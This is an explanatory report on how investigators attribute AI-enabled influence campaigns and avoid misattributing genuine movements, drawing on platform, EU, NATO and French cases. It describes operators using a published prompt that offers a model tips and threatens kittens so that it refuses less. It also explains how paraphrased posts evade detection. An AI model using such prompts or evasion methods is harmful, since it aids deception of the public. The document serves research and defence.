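# Attributing AI-enabled influence campaigns: standards of evidence and the protection of real movements

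## What an attribution claims, and how real movements get caught in it

An influence operation is an organized effort to affect what an audience thinks or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. An attribution is a reasoned finding, public or internal, about who is responsible for such an operation. Governments, social media platforms, AI companies, academic researchers and commercial security firms have together made many attributions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed hundreds of covert networks since it began reporting on them. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), these networks came from 81 countries and targeted audiences in at least 135. Russia was the source of 53, Iran of 41 and China of 14.

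Influence networks seldom need to invent a cause, because they can join existing arguments about a war, an election or immigration. They post alongside people who sincerely hold the views they express, so an attribution often risks implicating someone innocent. A misattribution is one that names the wrong actor or treats real people as fakes or agents.

### The vocabulary

Several terms in this field overlap, and people who use them loosely end up accusing more widely than they meant to.

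"Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is Meta's term, defined in its policy *Inauthentic Behavior*, for networks in which false identities are central and operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The term applies regardless of what the accounts post, and the operators may be in the same country as their audience. Meta uses "foreign interference" only when they are in a different country. An earlier version of the policy also had a category for operations attributable to a government, "government interference". Meta thus treated deception, foreign location and state control as separate findings, but newspaper accounts of its takedowns (removals of whole networks) often do not distinguish them.

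Academics usually study the broader category of coordinated behavior, in which accounts act together more than chance and shared interests would explain. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, point out that outsiders can measure how similarly accounts behave from the data platforms release, but often cannot establish whether the accounts are authentic. They also describe organic synchronization, in which people who have never spoken to each other converge on the same hashtag or meme because they share a mood or an identity. Astroturfing deliberately imitates this to create the appearance of grassroots support.

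A bot is an account whose posting is automated. It is not necessarily fake or foreign. A water agency can use a bot to publish flood warnings under its own name without deceiving anyone, and a person may write every post on a convincing fake account. "Inauthentic account" is the better term for an account that misrepresents who runs it, whether that is a person or a program.

An organic movement consists of people acting on their own convictions, whether or not they organize, take funding or use AI tools. Real campaigns hand out scripts, schedule their posts and pay staff, which can look like an influence operation to outsiders.

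The European Union has its own term, "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), which its diplomatic arm, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses in annual threat reports. EEAS (2026) defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behavior that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies. FIMI does not require fake accounts, so an openly state-run broadcaster can qualify.

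EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed, while noting signs that they were coordinated with Russian or Chinese assets. It also classed 86 percent of about 3,000 of the most active channels as "state-aligned", a group whose owners it has not identified. EEAS counts these channels as covert assets, and it may have good grounds for each one. But someone who sincerely holds fringe views can also be aligned with a foreign government, and readers can't tell from the label alone how many such people are in the group.

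### Who does the accusing

Each kind of accuser has different evidence. Platforms hold technical records of the accounts, AI companies hold the prompts that operators typed into their models, and governments have intelligence that they rarely publish. Commercial firms sell findings based partly on private data. Journalists and academics mostly rely on public information.

As a result, attributions are often repeated. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a partner centre on hybrid threats, reviewed 59 research reports. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 made none. An inherited attribution is one that an organization repeats without access to the evidence behind it. When three organizations name the same culprit,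 one may have made the finding and the other two repeated it.

A company that receives another's findings can treat them as a lead for its own investigation instead of repeating them as a conclusion. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how Meta gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, its findings about a Russian-origin network, and how OpenAI then ran its own investigation and found the same people at work in its own systems. This is stronger evidence than if OpenAI had only repeated Meta's findings, although OpenAI still began by looking where Meta had pointed.

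### Seven claims in one sentence

"Kremlin-backed bots fueled the protests" is a short sentence with a great deal packed into it. Pamment and Smith single out "Kremlin-backed" as an undefined euphemism that leaves the government's actual part unclear. The rest of such a sentence is no better. An accusation of this kind can assert up to seven separate things:

1. Fake identity: the accounts hide who runs them.
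2. Common direction: one person or organization directs them.
3. Foreign location: the people running them are in another country.
4. State direction: a government directs the work or pays for it.
5. Use of AI: software wrote the posts, made the pictures or ran the accounts.
6. Effect: the campaign reached people, or moved them.
7. Dependence: without the operation the movement would be much smaller, or would not exist.

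Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, as an invented case shows. The residents of a river town are fighting a plan for a copper smelter, and thirty accounts with false names join in online, so claim 1 is true. But the accounts may belong to thirty employees of the smelting company, each afraid of losing a job, with nobody directing them. If one person runs all thirty, claim 2 is also true, but that person may keep a bakery on the main street. If the operator is abroad, claim 3 is true, but the operator may be an emigrant with parents still in the town, or a marketing firm working for a rival smelter, with no government involved. If the firm's client is a ministry, claim 4 is true, but the firm's staff may still write every post by hand. If they switch to a chatbot, claim 5 is true, but the posts may reach only the other fake accounts. If one post spreads and brings a few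 hundred new names to the residents' petition, claims 1 to 6 are all true. Claim 7 is still false, because the residents' association had four thousand members and a lawyer two years before the first fake account opened.

Three real cases show that locating a network's operators does not establish whom they work for. In August 2026 Meta described 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets and journalists, filled their websites with AI-written articles, and argued for supporting Ukraine's military. Meta traced the network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, and its account mentions no government. Another network, run from Israel, used 1,044 Instagram accounts to push partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacks on the government in Iran and Angola, and hostility to immigrants in France, Britain and Australia. Meta judged it a business, probably working for several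 clients, so the operators' location gave little clue to whose interests they served. In a third network, freelancers in France and Spain appear to have worked for Russians who wanted to hide the campaign's origin, and the freelancers' location helped them do so.

A campaign can also be state-directed without being foreign. Meta removed a network that had used generative AI to promote Pakistan's central government to Pakistanis, and attributed the network to the media wing of the country's military.

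Claim 6 needs particular care because announcements usually give follower counts. Meta's March report described an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts with about 41,000 followers between them, which drew negligible engagement from genuine communities. The Iranian network in its August report had 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers. Its operators also wrote to politicians and newsrooms proposing joint posts, but none accepted. A spokesperson described the network's engagement as "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). So people did see the material, but neither follower count shows whether it changed anyone's mind.

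Careful attributions are explicit about how much they claim. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, set out a range of wordings, from "actors based in" a country, which asserts only a location, to naming the individuals, their organization and the state they served. They also describe a recurring difficulty in attribution, which is separating the originator of a campaign from everyone else who spreads similar or identical content.

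### Why operations choose real grievances

An influence campaign that takes up an existing grievance gains an audience, a vocabulary and a supply of true stories to link to. Its accounts also go unnoticed among thousands of other angry ones. EEAS found that specific events, mostly breaking news or elections, triggered nearly half of the incidents it recorded in 2025, and that the perpetrators exploited demonstrations and riots throughout the year to make countries look chaotic.

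The Iranian network in the March report is a detailed example of this method. Its better-developed personas, including a supposed American political scientist and a women's rights activist, reshared posts by real, prominent pro-Palestinian voices, added captions and tagged the authors. Meta thinks the aim was to gain legitimacy by association and get the authors to repost. The network also created brands meant to look like a local grassroots movement. A different Iranian operation, aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa, invented nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. Meta reports that it made their profile images by putting activist symbols over pictures of local people, then posted in real activist groups on Facebook.

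An investigator may find that fake accounts are connected to well-known activists, that the operation and the movement share themes, and that both post in the same groups. Concluding from this that the activists belong to the network would be careless, because the evidence would look the same if the operation had copied the activists and followed them around, as these operations do. Under Meta's policy, when operators co-opt or target an authentic community, the company may remove the operators and let the uninvolved people stay. Politicians who cite the announcement of an operation don't have to make that distinction.

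People whom an operation has persuaded are even harder to classify. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, simulated Telegram with a language model playing 100 real channels, and planted an invented campaign among them. In each of two runs, fifteen ordinary channels began restating the campaign's story. Software that looks for channels with suspiciously similar content flagged eleven of those fifteen, against roughly half of the other ordinary channels. The numbers are small and the software performed badly overall, so the gap is suggestive at most. Still, its direction is worrying, because a channel that has sincerely taken up an idea, even a planted one, has not joined a campaign but looks as if it had when judged by content alone.

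Press coverage can make a claim that the investigator avoided. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described foreign attempts to manipulate "legitimate public debates", including one about American data centers. SlashGear then ran the headline *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, though its article conceded that the campaign may have had little direct effect.

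### What AI changes, for operators and for everyone else

Claim 5 is no longer a notable finding. In its August 2026 report, Meta found generative AI in every network it described, with uses ranging from profile photos to automated production of text, pictures and video. EEAS counted AI in 27 percent of its 2025 incidents, or 147 cases, up from 41 the year before. The two figures measure different things, because Meta counts even a single generated portrait and can see inside the accounts, while EEAS relies on its own monitoring and open sources. By either measure, AI use has become common among operators, so it can distinguish them from ordinary people only if ordinary people don't use it.

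Investigators miss the copy-paste signal most. Older operations exposed themselves by posting the same sentence from many accounts. To test what happens when operations stop doing this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted AI-written campaigns in real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels. A search for identical text found the copy-paste campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance when each channel posted its own paraphrase. Searching for simultaneous posts failed when the channels spread their posts over six hours, and searching for shared links failed when they left the links out. None of these evasions requires anything extra from an operator. Software that compares meaning instead of wording still caught the busy campaigns but struggled to pick out the quiet ones.

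Operators do not always try to make their content convincing. EEAS describes AI texts built on near-identical templates across languages, and videos that an ordinary viewer can recognize as fake. Much of the 2025 material was bulk output that drew little genuine engagement.

AI also lets a small team run many fake personas. In an arrangement the Israeli firm's operators called "Mother-Child", clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the network's main pages, to make the pages look popular. A Russian-origin network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with an index of national sovereignty, research papers by nonexistent authors, and analysts who spoke to the camera in generated videos. Even so, Meta put its following at about 200 accounts on Facebook and 200 on Instagram.

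The next step is software that runs the personas as well as writing for them. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates such campaigns, warns that AI-run accounts can sustain ordinary-looking identities over time, so checking content is not enough. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) argues that automation is a matter of degree, since automated agents may work alongside political strategists, local-language specialists and influencers. An attribution should therefore specify what the AI did, because "AI-powered" can mean anything from a translated slogan to a self-running network.

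Meta says that detection based on behavior still works, because it found all the networks in its report through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. That is good evidence about those networks, but the report would not include a network that none of these methods can detect.

Genuine campaigners use the same tools. A volunteer writing in a second language may have a chatbot fix the grammar, and a tenants' group may ask for forty versions of one letter so that the council does not discard them as form mail. The resulting text is fluent, varied and on message, much like an influence operation's. Readers cannot tell the two apart by eye, since people recognize AI text with only 50 to 52 percent accuracy, according to earlier research cited in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026). Even a flawless detector would settle only claim 5 of the seven.

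In the Telegram simulation, one model wrote for all the ordinary channels, so their posts resembled each other about 40 times more closely than those of real channels do, and no detection method could pick out the planted campaign. Real posts are far more varied, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis take the result as a warning that, as more people write or edit with language models, genuine posts may lose some of the variety that now makes campaigns stand out.

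### Two ways to be wrong

A false accusation treats real people as fakes or agents, or blames an operation on someone who did not run it. Investigators can also miss an operation, which then continues, because they mistake its accounts for ordinary users or never look.

The first mistake harms the people accused. They may lose their accounts, and with them the means to object. They also lose standing, because an official who can describe their complaint as foreign no longer has to answer it. The official can then ignore everyone who shares the complaint, including people no investigator examined. The accuser loses credibility only later, if at all, when it next has a true finding to publish. The operation may even benefit, since it gets credit for a movement it did not create.

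A missed operation harms its audience first, because people misjudge who is speaking to them and how many others agree. It also harms the individuals it attacks; EEAS counted nearly 140 such targets in 2025, most of them political figures. The severity of the harm depends on claim 6, on which researchers disagree. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how posts spread in the 2019 British election. In their models of state-backed campaigns elsewhere, however, several sets of operation accounts could spread content at least as far as the best-placed accounts in the network. Spreading posts is not the same as changing opinions, but these findings are reason enough not to assume that missed operations are harmless.

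Given the same evidence, an accuser who sets a higher standard of proof will make fewer false accusations but miss more operations. The platform or ministry that sets the standard bears only a small part of the harm from either error, while the real movement being impersonated bears much of it. Impostors speak in the movement's name until someone finds them, and then its members have to show that they were never part of the network.

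## Gathering evidence on who is behind a campaign

An investigator who finds impostors in a movement still has to work out who runs them, usually from traces the operators left by accident. Pamment and Smith proposed a scheme for sorting this evidence, and companies and public bodies have since adapted it. The scheme separates the kind of evidence from its source, so readers can ask what evidence supports a finding even when the accuser won't publish the details.

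### The evidence matrix

Technical evidence consists of the traces that equipment and accounts leave, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), domain registrations and payments. Behavioral evidence is what the accounts do, including when they post and whom they repost. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and the apparent motive. Each kind can come from open sources, a company's proprietary records or classified intelligence.

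| Source | Technical | Behavioral | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Posting, cross-posting, sharing, following | Content, language, political setting, who benefits |
| Proprietary | Records of account creation and logins | The same, plus private groups and attempts to evade controls | The same, plus earlier takedowns |
| Classified | Intercepted signals, company data under warrant | The same, plus intercepts and informants | The same, plus secret political assessments |

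The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment, which weighs the risk of a libel suit, the privacy of bystanders, the safety of the researchers and the diplomatic consequences of naming a government. The assessment is not evidence for any of the seven claims, but these concerns shape what the public reads. The EEAS reportedly softened an April 2020 report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. In the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election, redactions removed 46 percent of the section on influence operations. A vague public attribution may therefore rest on strong evidence or on very little, and readers have no way to tell which.

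*A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated the scheme for ADAC.io, an EU research project. In a talk that year, *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, Palmertz (2025) put triangulation at the center of the scheme: analysts should collect all three kinds of evidence, record the gaps, and never rely on a single indicator. Palmertz also warned of "overattribution" (drawing strong conclusions from weak signals) and of confirmation bias among analysts who expect to find interference. Smith and colleagues applied the framework to Russian operations concerning Ukraine and concluded that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two of the three categories.

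That is a sensible minimum, but an investigator can fill in every cell of the matrix without considering what that cell would contain if the accounts belonged to sincere people.

### Technical traces

Technical evidence is mainly relevant to common direction and foreign location (claims 2 and 3). A platform's login records can also be strong evidence of fake identity (claim 1), for instance if forty accounts with different names all post from one phone.

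After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, used open sources to find the new websites that had replaced them. They watched RT's social media accounts for unfamiliar web addresses, then compared the sites' registration dates, servers and Google Analytics codes, which website owners use to count visitors. They accepted a site as RT's only if it matched on at least two technical indicators. Some of the new sites used an RT name server, a machine that directs visitors to a site.

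The two-match rule works only if one of the matches is hard to copy. An Analytics code sits in a page's public source, so anyone could paste RT's code into an unrelated site. Getting RT's name server to handle that site would require RT's cooperation or a break-in.

The case of fondfbr.ru is much weaker. The site belongs to a Russian foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late mercenary leader who also founded the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St. Petersburg. Smith and colleagues list several suspicious features: a Russian registrar, a registrant named only as "Private Person", a server address shared with about 1,700 other sites, and free security certificates renewed about every 90 days. They accept that each feature is common on harmless sites but argue that the combination raises confidence. It shouldn't raise confidence by much, because these features tend to occur together.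 A small Russian charity with a volunteer webmaster and no budget could easily have all four. The connection to Prigozhin identifies the site, and the investigators knew about that connection before they looked up the registration.

Operators can use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their traffic appear to come from somewhere else, or rent servers in a country they want to implicate. Pamment and Smith describe a study of trolling on news sites in which the IP address was the only clue to where commenters were, and warn that relying on so little data can produce false attributions. Genuine activists use VPNs too, especially if they fear an employer or the police. Local chapters of a movement often use the same web host and page template, and rely on the one member who knows how to register a domain.

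Financial records are the best technical way to show that a state is directing a campaign (claim 4), though investigators outside companies and law enforcement rarely get them. Even a confirmed payment does not by itself show that a movement's members are fake, because real movements also take grants, sometimes from abroad.

### Patterns of behavior

Behavioral evidence mostly supports the claim that the same person or group directs a set of accounts, but real campaigns coordinate their posts too. With statistical tests, researchers try to estimate how much similarity shared interests alone would produce. Some patterns suggest common direction even without such tests.

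At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. Some cited the Russian news agency Tass and others cited RIA Novosti, which in turn cited the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a known propagandist. When Smith and colleagues put the publication times in order, they found that Tass had published the story before Marochko posted it. This is better evidence of coordination than speed alone, because strangers who share an interest may well post within minutes of each other, but they can't quote a post that does not exist yet. Marochko might have telephoned Tass first, which would be innocent between a source and a news agency, but the published citations would still not show how the story actually spread.

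Analysts often record a campaign's behavior with DISARM, a catalog of about 391 techniques that influence operations use. Smith and colleagues apply it to a campaign claiming that Poland planned to annex western Ukraine. The campaign forged billboards showing a Polish general, put a BBC logo on a fabricated video, and cut a speech by Poland's president to change its meaning. The catalog has entries for all of these, but also for "Identify Existing Fissures" and "Create Localised Content", which union organizers routinely do too. A long list of matching techniques is therefore weak evidence that a campaign is an influence operation. Forgeries and impersonations are stronger evidence, since honest campaigners have little reason to use them.

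Operations that follow and repost real activists, as the Iranian network did, can also put those activists at the center of an investigator's network map.

### Who benefits, and who says the same thing

Contextual evidence is the easiest to gather and the most common. Of the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 95 percent analyzed the geopolitical background or the narratives, and most did both. Only 15 percent checked who owned a website. A foreigner's mistakes in a text can suggest that it came from abroad, and a text that suits a government's aims can suggest state direction, but contextual evidence can't establish either. Emigrants make the same mistakes, and anyone can use a chatbot to remove them.

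Asking who benefits from a campaign provides only weak evidence of who is behind it, because the list can be long. The river town's campaign against a copper smelter would benefit the residents, rival smelters, copper-exporting countries, the mayor's opponent and any government that wants the country to look ungovernable. An investigator will be tempted to pick the name already on file. Pamment and Smith suspect that something similar has skewed the published record. About half the reports in their sample named actors in Russia, which they explain partly by researchers' familiarity with Russian methods and the precedents for naming Russia.

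Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adds two complications: several countries often have similar priorities, and some have designed campaigns to look like another country's work. In such a false-flag campaign, asking who benefits points to the wrong country.

The fewer people a campaign benefits, the more the benefit helps identify who is behind it. If a hundred supposed Canadians praise the procurement record of an obscure minister in a distant country, few people other than the minister have a reason to arrange it. But if a hundred Canadians oppose a war, the benefit to the enemy government is almost no evidence that it arranged the opposition, because sincere opposition would benefit it just as much.

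The claim that a campaign echoes state media has a similar defect. A campaign's messages can match a state broadcaster's because the campaigners copied the broadcaster, the broadcaster copied the campaigners, both reacted to the same event, or one office directed both. Only the last explanation supports an accusation of state direction.

In a Swedish case, the broadcaster copied the protesters. Parents and activists protested against social services' use of a law called LVU to take children into care. In a textbook from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the terrorism researcher Magnus Ranstorp describes how a foreign influencer took up the cause. In January 2022 the influencer posted a video of a Syrian man who said the authorities had kidnapped his children. Al Jazeera and TRT Arabic, the Arabic channel of Turkey's state broadcaster, then covered the campaign uncritically. An analyst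 who compared the protesters' posts with TRT's reports that February would have found a match, even though the protest came first. The kidnapping story was false and led to threats against Swedish social workers, but neither fact makes the parents foreign agents.

Similarities between a campaign's messages and a government's are useful evidence only when public sources can't explain them. A campaigner who uses a ministry's phrase an hour before the ministry publishes it probably has a contact there. An error that appears in both the campaign's and the government's material is also useful evidence if it was never public. Changing position on the same day as a foreign government is weaker evidence, since the government's loyal admirers would do the same.

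### What an AI company can see

An AI company may be able to see what an operator asked for when generating an account's posts, whereas a platform's investigators see the posts themselves. A request to write as a retired nurse in Ohio is evidence that the operator planned a false identity, and a request for thirty replies from thirty different people suggests that one party is directing the accounts that post them. Records of these requests also show directly that the operator used AI (claim 5), so investigators don't have to guess from the style of the posts.

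The language of the prompts can suggest where the operator is from, and access records can show working hours, shared logins and the country a connection came from. People who run fake accounts for a living also have office work to do, and they may upload internal documents that few outsiders ever see. A weekly report uploaded for the chatbot to polish, for example, may name the project, its targets or the department that ordered it.

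Most of these clues can have innocent explanations, since immigrants may prompt in their first language and real campaigns also ask for many versions of one message. Work reports are harder to explain innocently, but employees exaggerate to their bosses, so a report of a million views doesn't establish that the campaign got them. A contractor may also draft a pitch to a ministry that never hires it.

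The company usually can't see whether the operator posted the text, who read it or who paid for the work. It loses sight of the operation when the operator moves to another model. Linvill and Warren (2024) documented such a move unusually clearly in *Digital Yard Signs*, although they worked from outside, at Clemson University. They found at least 686 accounts on X that used AI to reply to real people's posts about American elections. By late September 2024 the accounts had produced more than 130,000 posts, including replies about sports that were probably camouflage.

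The software sometimes posted parts of its instructions by mistake. In May one account introduced itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. From June the leaks came from Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Some replies mentioned saving kittens and receiving a $2,000 tip. Linvill and Warren traced these remarks to a standard prompt, published by Dolphin's creator, that promises the model money for obedience and threatens to kill kittens if it refuses. The leaks show which tools the operators used and when they switched, but not who the operators were, since anyone could have copied the prompt from the creator's blog.

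The network's accounts were fake, under common direction and run with AI. They posed as conservatives, supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic Senate candidates and defended North Carolina's voter identification law. They also took sides in Republican primaries for the Senate in Ohio and the House in Arizona. Linvill and Warren judged it "possible, if not likely" that the campaign was domestic, because they thought it too large and skilled for a lone enthusiast and its choice of targets unlike a foreign state's.

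That inference rests on who benefits, and it is fairly good because few foreign governments care who wins a House primary in Arizona. But it is better evidence that the client was American than that the operator was, since a political consultant in Phoenix could have hired a firm in any country.

### A Ukrainian case from start to finish

Smith and colleagues apply all three kinds of evidence to a single attribution case concerning corruption in Ukraine. Russian propaganda exploits this issue, and Ukrainians also rank it among their main concerns, so the case is a hard test of whether the method can distinguish an influence operation from public anger.

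Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications and Osavul, a company with an AI-based monitoring system, collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption from X, Telegram, Facebook, YouTube and news sites between July and December 2023. The analysts identified 86 "information incidents", each a cluster of at least six messages on one theme. They classed incidents as pro-Kremlin based on the narrative and the channels that spread it. They found seven recurring narratives, including the claims that Ukraine resells Western weapons and that elites profit while ordinary soldiers suffer.

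The analysts next looked at how the material spread. In a subset of 50 incidents, multiple Telegram channels had reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Many posts led back to the channel Politika Strany, and some of the channels that forwarded them were imitating local Ukrainian media. Under posts by well-known Ukrainian outlets, 11 accounts left 19 identical or nearly identical comments accusing President Zelenskyy and the United States of profiting from military aid. The wording matched templates from the Telegram channel Digital Army of Russia, which distributes comments with instructions for posting them.

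The last kind of evidence was contextual. The narratives resembled Russian state messaging, state outlets amplified them, and activity rose after Zelenskyy visited Washington in December. Smith and colleagues rated the technical evidence moderate to high and the other two kinds high. They concluded with high confidence that the operation was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia.

The templates are the best evidence in the case. They tie particular comments to a particular source of instructions, a link that ordinary anger about corruption would not produce. The imitation news channels are good evidence of false identity. The contextual evidence deserves much less weight than it received. The analysts had selected incidents partly for their resemblance to Kremlin narratives, so they learned nothing new by finding that resemblance. The rise after the Washington visit is also what one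 would expect from Ukrainians who follow the news.

The evidence supports the claim that an operation with Russian connections was at work in this debate, but not that everyone in the 86 incidents was part of it. Smith and colleagues note that unwitting people and non-state actors did some of the amplifying. The "state-coordinated" end of their finding is also doubtful by their own criteria. They expect proof of coordination to involve things like contracts, technical support or shared information, but they had no direct records of payments or contracts.

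### Inherited attributions

Most of the reports Pamment and Smith reviewed repeated or built on another organization's attribution, usually a platform's. Before announcing a takedown, the platform would brief a small group of trusted researchers and point them to public examples, and the researchers would publish a supporting report at about the same time as the announcement. Three organizations with such access, Graphika, the Atlantic Council and the Stanford Internet Observatory, produced about half of the reports in the sample.

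These reports can explain very well how an operation worked, but they add little evidence about who ran it, because the researchers start from the platform's attribution and study accounts the platform chose. If the platform has wrongly included a real activist, the activist's posts will be in the sample and will look just like the posts of someone who agrees with the campaign. The researchers usually can't check the login records that led to the accusation. Graphika said in a 2020 report that it could not independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. Other reports stated attributions as fact even where the researchers recognized that nobody outside the platform could verify them.

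A second report is stronger evidence if its investigators had their own data, as OpenAI did when it followed up Meta's lead, and stronger still if they have a record of publishing disagreements. Pamment and Smith doubt that favored researchers often contradict the companies they depend on for access.

Investigators can also use earlier attributions as evidence in new cases. Microsoft's version of the matrix classifies patterns from earlier takedowns as proprietary contextual evidence, and the Ukrainian analysts noted that 418 of the sources in their data had previous links to information operations. Such records are useful when the earlier findings were right, but a wrong finding turns the person it misidentified into a "known" asset and makes anyone who resembles that person look more suspicious.

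### Degrees of state involvement

To replace vague labels such as "Kremlin-backed", Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that the security scholar Jason Healey devised in 2012 for cyberattacks. Its two lowest grades describe governments that try to stop an attack, or would like to but can't. The other eight, with the evidence that would support each, look like this for influence operations:

| Grade | The government's part | Evidence to look for |
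|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows of the operation and lets it continue | Awareness without action; some benefit to the state |
| Encouraged | Encourages outsiders who run it | Officials repeat its themes; content suits state aims |
| Shaped | Gives outsiders some support | Informal contacts, shared board members, themes that shift with official ones |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and assists them | Shared information, contracts, technical help |
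| Ordered | Commands outsiders who act for it | Proof of command, substantial money or equipment |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without approval | Official involvement, and proof that nobody authorized it |
| Executed or integrated (two grades) | Controls it directly | Government staff and resources |

The scale is more precise, but its lower grades can apply to a movement that has had no dealings with a foreign government. Suppose foreign officials praise the river town's residents, whose protest happens to suit those officials' policy. This matches the evidence listed for "encouraged", even though the residents have had no contact with anyone abroad. Healey wanted to help policymakers decide which government to hold responsible, and a foreign official's conduct matters for that decision. But applying "encouraged" to the residents would count the officials' words as evidence against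 the residents.

The EEAS introduced a related EU tool, the FIMI Exposure Matrix, in March 2025, drawing partly on the Pamment and Smith framework. It sorts channels by their connection to a state. Official channels and state-controlled outlets are relatively easy to classify. State-linked channels have hidden ties that investigators have established, and state-aligned channels behave in ways that suggest a tie nobody has confirmed.

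Sincere people can end up in the "state-aligned" category just by agreeing with a foreign government. An operation requires some connection between people, such as payment, instructions, shared staff, shared control of accounts or advance notice of what the state will say. An investigator who has found such a connection can name it, and the accused can answer it. If the investigator has found only consistent agreement, "repeats Russian government positions" is an accurate description that leaves the reason for the agreement open.

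Smith and colleagues found that the Telegram channel of Yuriy Podolyaka, a pro-Kremlin commentator with more than three million subscribers, was on the Russian media regulator's register. They take this to confirm the channel's formal alignment with the state's communication aims. Registration does show a formal relationship with the regulator, but not who chooses what Podolyaka writes.

### The contractor and the client

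Even conclusive evidence against an operator may not show who ordered the work. Pamment and Smith counted the platform takedowns that named a culprit. Public relations and marketing firms were named in 21 percent, more than any other category, and governments in only 7 percent. These firms were probably working for someone, but a platform's technical records can't show for whom. Identifying the client takes financial records or private messages from outside the platform.

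Viginum, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, investigated a campaign against the left-wing party La France Insoumise before the March 2026 municipal elections. The campaign attacked the party's candidates in Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix, and accused two of them of serious crimes. Viginum classed those accusations as manifestly inaccurate or misleading.

Four websites appeared between February 9 and 19. A commercial service hid their server addresses, but the sites ran on WordPress, common publishing software with a feature called a pingback. When the investigators sent each site a pingback request, its server replied directly and revealed its address. The sites shared a server address and a page template, and images on three of them carried the same author's name. Viginum concluded with high confidence that the sites formed a single system. It also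 found 21 Facebook accounts that had posted the same link under a candidate's post between 12:01 and 12:02 a.m. on March 6.

Viginum then connected two more sites to the system. One claimed to speak for a revived Islamist group and praised a supposed Muslim voting project that listed the party's candidates. The other belonged to an invented Catholic nationalist association that warned against the same project. Allied campaigns may have good reasons to share a webmaster, but a Catholic nationalist group would not share one with the Islamists it denounces, so common control is strong evidence of deception here.

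The evidence that the campaign was foreign was more mixed. Viginum found Hebrew characters in one site's metadata and a TikTok account located in Israel, and some accounts had shared hashtags and posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organization. But a French supporter of Israel might share those posts, and a French web designer might use a Hebrew keyboard. Further technical work led Viginum to BlackCore, an Israeli company with no legal registration, whose methods and amplification tools resembled those used in the campaign. Viginum judged the company "probably" responsible but said it could not yet establish the operators' exact role.

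L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* reports that Viginum also suspected the company of interfering in those elections and of operating in Angola and Togo. Working in so many places would be consistent with having several customers. Viginum's chief, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the service could not identify "the sponsor or sponsors", according to 112.ua's *BlackCore Digital Interference in Elections Exposed by France*.

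France could still declare the campaign foreign interference because its definition doesn't require a foreign client. Viginum's criteria require a potential threat to the nation's fundamental interests, misleading content, and deliberate mass distribution by artificial or automated means. They also require direct or indirect involvement by a foreign state or a foreign non-state entity, and a private company is enough. The finding therefore supports claim 3 but is not an accusation against the Israeli government. It is also compatible with a French client, in which case people in France paid a foreign company to smear candidates in their own elections.

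## Telling coordinated fakes from organized activists in posting data

Viginum could connect the websites attacking La France Insoumise because their server revealed its address. Researchers outside platforms and governments seldom get evidence like that. They usually have only posting data (who posted what, and when), which they search for signs of coordination. But real movements can show these signs too, because their organizers spend much of their time getting people to say the same thing at the same time.

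### Building a coordination network

Many researchers use some version of the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). It produces a coordination network, a map on which each point is an account and a tie joins two accounts that behaved alike, even if they never interacted. The investigator makes a choice at every step, and each choice affects how many genuine people look suspicious.

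1. Choose an action that accounts might share, such as retweeting the same post, linking to the same page or using the same picture. If ordinary users do it all the time, the map will fill up with ordinary users. Share buttons on news sites, for instance, give thousands of strangers an identical message to post.
2. Link each account to the items it shared, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge. Pacheco and colleagues required at least five images in one test and ten retweets in another. A lower minimum lets in accounts that match by luck.
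3. Project the result onto the accounts alone, by removing the items and drawing a tie between any two accounts that had one in common. At this point a popular video ties everyone who shared it to everyone else who did.
4. Weight each tie by the similarity of the two accounts. A plain count of shared items makes people who post all day look alike, so researchers usually discount popular items and measure overlap relative to how much each account posts.
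5. Set a time window if timing matters. A longer window ties together more strangers.
6. Set a threshold and delete the weaker ties. A high threshold removes most accidental ties, along with some real ones.
7. Extract the clusters. The simplest rule groups any accounts that a chain of ties connects, so one accidental tie can pull in a bystander. Stricter rules require each member to have ties to several others.

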